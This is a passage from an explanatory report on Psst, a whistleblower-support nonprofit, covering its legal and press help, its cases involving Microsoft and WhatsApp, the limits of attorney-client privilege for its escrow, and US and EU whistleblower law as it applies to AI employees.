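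In the advertisement, Psst asked for experience with TEEs but did not mention the Rendezvous Protocol or independent servers. It may therefore be planning to rely mainly on TEEs. Psst would then not have to recruit several organisations to run servers, but depositors would have to trust the chipmaker more. In December 2026, Psst still described pattern recognition across deposits as a feature of "upcoming versions".

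## Legal advice, work with journalists, and the limits of legal protection

### What happens after a request

After Psst finds a match, the next step is a conversation with a lawyer. An insider who asks for help gets a free consultation and can stay anonymous. The lawyer answers questions about what the insider has seen and explains the options, such as reporting it to a regulator, taking it to Congress, talking to a journalist or doing nothing. Gibson is licensed in California, and the staff attorney, Kristin Brown, is licensed in New York and Washington, DC. If Psst can't take a case, it tries to refer the insider to someone else, such as an employment lawyer in the insider's jurisdiction.

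According to AIWI, Psst can also help pay for legal fees, court costs, security, mental health care and living expenses during a case, including costs the insider has yet to incur. But Psst decides each request individually, and AIWI describes the defence fund as small, so insiders can't count on it. Psst also refers people to mental health experts and to others who have spoken out for emotional support, according to its *How we can help*. After a story appears, Psst arranges meetings with officials and pushes for hearings or policy changes.

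Psst doesn't focus on individual labour disputes with little public interest, though it will refer people to specialists. It also isn't the best place for cases involving classified information. Giving classified material to a lawyer who lacks the right clearance can be a crime, even when legal privilege applies.

### Taking a story to a journalist

Psst develops a story before it approaches the press. Scorah told CJR that it brings journalists something "a little bit farther along than just another tip in the wild". It then looks for a trusted reporter who specialises in the subject. If it knows that a reporter is already investigating the story, it may try to connect them with the insider. This should save insiders from pitching a document they only partly understand to the wrong newspaper, but it also gives Psst considerable influence over who tells the story.

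Psst's first case concerned Microsoft's sale of AI and cloud services to oil companies, which The Atlantic exposed in September 2024. A co-founder of a Microsoft employee group wrote in Fortune (2024) that Microsoft sold more of this technology to the fossil fuel industry than all other vendors combined. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had defended such work by saying it would help oil companies move to clean energy, according to reddmonitor's *Microsoft won't save the planet*.

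Accounts differ on whether the source was one person or a group. GIJN refers to a single Microsoft whistleblower, and Psst's *Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI* names her as Holly Alpine, a former sustainability manager. But Futurism says several employees spoke to The Atlantic's reporter, Karen Hao. Alpine also campaigned with colleagues. She and Will Alpine sent Microsoft's leaders an eight-page memo in 2021, and Drilled describes her as one of the faces of an employee-led effort. The accounts are consistent if Psst helped one named person whose concerns many colleagues shared.

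Those colleagues had found each other inside the company, without an escrow. The Safe opened four months after the article appeared, so it can't have matched them.

Psst's best-known client is Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. He alleges that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024. That November he complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, and in December he told Zuckerberg about the complaint. Meta fired him in February 2025, and he sued for retaliation that September. Gibson was one of his attorneys, and Psst helped Baig find an employment lawyer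 who would take the case at no cost to him.

WhatsApp replied that Baig had lost his job for poor performance and was making "distorted claims". It also disputed that he had been head of security, describing him as a software engineering manager with several directors above him. In response, Gibson sent reporters emails in which Meta employees used the title.

Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report specified kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claim without deciding whether WhatsApp was insecure, and left him free to try again. She found that Baig had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules, or set out the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v.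 Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* reports that she also found his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls.

By late October 2026, Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argues that the complaint repeats theories the court has rejected and fails to show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December.

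Nothing suggests that Baig's case came from a match either, and Gibson has not linked any match to a public case. Psst's two best-known cases therefore show how its lawyers and press contacts can help someone who is already willing to speak.

### Is a deposit privileged?

Psst tells insiders that their conversations with its lawyers are privileged and that "we can't be compelled to disclose" them. In the United States, privilege generally protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client who is seeking legal advice, which is why Psst has depositors confirm that they want legal advice. Privilege can also protect people who have not yet hired the lawyer.

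A useful precedent is *Barton v. U.S. District Court* (2005), in which a federal appeals court held that answers to a law firm's online questionnaire were privileged because the people filling it in were prospective clients looking for a lawyer. The firm had posted the form for people who might join a lawsuit against a drug manufacturer, and the manufacturer demanded four plaintiffs' answers to compare them with their later testimony. The court found the answers privileged even though the form, according to the opinion published by Justia, described its purpose as gathering "information about potential class members" and said that nobody would have a lawyer until they signed a fee agreement.

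Psst's position looks better than that law firm's, because its form asks depositors to say that they want legal advice. But the *Barton* court applied California law, and federal privilege rules would usually apply if a company sued under a federal statute. The same appeals court held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that a communication with several purposes is privileged only if its primary purpose is to get legal advice. A deposit made mainly to find a colleague or reach a reporter might fail that test, even if the depositor ticked the box for advice. No US court appears to have ruled on an escrow like the Safe.

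Psst's claim of legal privilege is weakest for private storage. Psst says that the Safe keeps information "protected under legal privilege" even while an insider is working out what it means, but a dated note that no lawyer will read is much like a diary. If the insider later sends the note to a lawyer, the message may be privileged, but the original note doesn't become privileged as a result. The Supreme Court applied this rule to existing documents in *Fisher v. United States* (1976).

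Even when a deposit is clearly privileged, its protection is limited. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells Psst that managers cut short a safety test, her employer normally can't make her reveal what she wrote to Psst, but it can ask her under oath whether the managers cut the test short and whether she copied any files.

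Names are less secure than most depositors probably assume, because US courts do not usually treat a client's identity as privileged. One exception is *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), in which an appeals court let a lawyer withhold the names of clients who had paid back taxes anonymously through him, but courts have since read that decision narrowly. Psst has less to reveal about an insider who gives it only a Signal username created for the purpose.

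Privilege also does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. An engineer can safely ask whether she broke the law by copying a file last month, but not how to steal another one. A company that calls its leaked data stolen property might try to use this exception. Under *United States v. Zolin* (1989), it would need to show some factual basis before a judge could read the messages privately to decide whether the exception applies. Psst refuses documents in the first message, which makes that message less likely to look like part of a theft.

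Sharing information with a journalist generally ends attorney-client privilege for that information. The source's protection then depends on the journalist's willingness and legal right to keep their identity secret. That legal right varies by state and is weaker in federal court.

### When two clients match

A match may improve two insiders' chances but give their lawyer a conflict of interest. For example, one depositor might want to expose the cancelled test, while the other is the manager who signed off on cancelling it. Advice that helps the first depositor could ruin the manager. Even allies may disagree later if one wants a quiet settlement and the other wants a front-page story.

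The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, generally require a lawyer with such a conflict to get both clients' informed written consent, and some conflicts are too serious for consent to cure. The rules also limit when a lawyer who has learned damaging information from a prospective client can represent someone on the opposing side. Psst's lawyers may discover the conflict only after reading both deposits, when they know too much to advise either person freely.

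Psst could use its referral network to send one of the two insiders to an outside lawyer, but sharing information with each other could then put their privilege at risk. New York's highest court held in *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016) that separately represented parties keep privilege over what they share only if litigation is pending or reasonably expected. Two people who are only comparing what they know might not qualify. If Psst represents both, their joint conversations should be privileged against the company, but usually not against each other if they end up in a dispute.

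### If a company subpoenas or sues Psst

A company that suspected a leak could subpoena Psst for deposits, names and records of contact. Psst could claim privilege, but a judge would decide whether it applied, and Psst might have to list the documents it was withholding. Psst would find it harder to claim privilege for records such as the date of a deposit than for the deposit itself. An order against Psst would matter more than one against the Safe's host, because the lawyers hold the key.

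*Anonymity and Other Civil Subpoenas*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation guide by Moore and Zimmerman, advises online services to notify the target of a subpoena promptly and notes that a strong privacy promise can legally oblige a service to fight for its users. Psst's promise is about as strong as it could be, because Psst says it will never disclose a depositor's identity or information unless the depositor decides otherwise. Keeping the promise could be expensive for an organisation with modest funding, and out-of-date contact details could make it hard to warn a depositor about a subpoena.

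A company could also sue Psst directly, for example by claiming that the group had encouraged employees to break confidentiality agreements. Even if the company lost, a long lawsuit could use up Psst's money and frighten future depositors, who wouldn't know what a judge might eventually order.

### Trade secrets

Many technical facts about an AI system could be trade secrets, so an engineer who shares them with an outsider may fear a lawsuit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also protects disclosures in court filings made under seal.

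The attorney route suits Psst well because an insider can use it before deciding whether to go to the government. But depositors confirm to Psst that they want legal advice, while the statute covers disclosures made to report or investigate a suspected crime. An engineer who thinks her company's testing schedule is lawful but reckless can get privileged advice about it and still have no immunity for the trade secrets she reveals to get it.

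The immunity may also come too late to prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had given company documents to his attorney and asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the resulting claim. The judge refused because the employee had not yet established why he took the documents or what he planned to do with them. The statute also does not excuse breaking into files or protect a disclosure to a journalist. Insiders are therefore safer describing a danger than its technical details. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret even when the method of testing it is.

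### When the concern breaks no law

Wilson and colleagues argue that AI employees fall into a gap in US whistleblower law. Federal statutes protect workers who report dangers in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and mining, but none does so specifically for AI. Forty-four states limit firings that offend public policy, but courts have required the employee to identify a specific violation of a statute. Two of the five authors worked for Psst, so their paper is advocacy as well as analysis, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes the same gap.

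Insiders have tried to get around the gap by presenting safety concerns as securities violations. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC, arguing in part that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues note that, oddly, this approach leaves employees with nothing to report if their company makes no safety promises. Many of the documents behind the Microsoft story had also gone to the SEC, in a complaint about omissions from the company's public statements, according to a passage from The Atlantic in Slashdot's *Microsoft Pushes AI For Climate Solutions While Marketing To Oil Giants*. Baig's difficulties in court show that this strategy can be a poor fit for technical concerns.

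Legal protection also depends on who receives the warning. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticises US law for punishing workers who report to the wrong audience. The table compares the main laws and proposals for AI insiders.

| Law | Who it covers | Which concerns | Who can receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
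| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who work on serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former AI workers, including contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses | Government officials, or people inside the company |
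| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, trainees and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employers, authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |

None of these laws treats a deposit with Psst as a protected report, because an insider who deposits a concern and waits for a match has not yet reported it to any of the recipients the laws list. Psst's lawyers can help an insider make a protected report, and the conversations beforehand may be privileged. California's general law also forbids employers from retaliating against employees because they think those employees might report a violation to the government, which could help an insider whose employer discovers they have been talking to Psst.

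SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It does not cover contractors or most ordinary engineers. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports, so some insiders now have another option besides the Safe.

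SB 53's indirect effect may be larger. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a promised test can now violate state law. Any California employee could then report the skipped test under the general statute, even if their job doesn't involve safety. The skipped test could also count as a "suspected violation of law" for the trade-secret immunity. A company can still write a vague framework, and an engineer who thinks the framework itself is inadequate is no better off unless the danger is catastrophic.

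The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would do more. Bullock and Arnold praise it mainly because it would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security even when no law was broken. It would also make contracts that waive these rights unenforceable. It would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and it probably would not cover reports of highly speculative harms. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026, and if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

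Wilson and colleagues wanted a broader law that would also cover reports about breaches of a company's public commitments and protect anyone who helps a whistleblower find legal or technical support, including organisations like Psst. But they too would protect only reports to the employer or the government, so the source for a story in The Atlantic would still face legal risk. Federal employees have more protection when they talk to reporters. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

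The EU's rules cover more people and give them a clearer route to the press. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. An insider can go public if the authorities fail to respond in time, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger or using official channels would risk retaliation. But giving information privately to a US nonprofit is neither an official report nor publication, and US legal privilege may not bind a European court. European insiders would be wise to speak to a local lawyer before using the Safe.

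Whistleblowers would still need support under better laws. Wilson and colleagues cite John Barnett, a Boeing employee who reported safety problems under a law written for aviation workers. The government took nearly four years to investigate his complaint of retaliation. Three more years passed before he gave evidence, and he killed himself before the questioning ended. After a second Boeing whistleblower died, ten more came forward. Wilson and colleagues say these employees had not known about one another and could have been harder to dismiss as a group.

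### A government office for AI whistleblowers

Some researchers would rather have the government receive these reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and fear of retaliation had discouraged over 40%. Beri and Baker recommend an office that would investigate tips, protect the people who send them, and pay them a share of any penalty, similar to the 10–30% that the SEC pays. Insiders could report anonymously through a lawyer or a website.

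The sample leaves out people who stayed silent and those whose reports led to nothing. It also provides little evidence about anonymity, since only 13% of these famous whistleblowers sought it, whereas most of Psst's clients do. The case for rewards is stronger than the sample alone suggests, because the SEC has long paid them. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold.

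Unlike Psst, a government office could demand a company's records or impose fines. It would also see every tip about the same company and could connect them without asking anyone to wait. But Beri and Baker designed the office to uncover violations of AI regulations, so it would have little to enforce where no regulation exists. Some insiders would also distrust it, especially government employees with concerns about the government.

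Rewards could discourage insiders from using an escrow. If an office paid only for new information, someone who waited for a match might lose the money to a colleague who reported first. That would help overcome the reluctance to go first, which Psst set out to address, but only for concerns that lead to a penalty. An engineer worried about a lawful but dangerous product would have nothing to gain from hurrying, and might still prefer to wait until someone else shared the concern.
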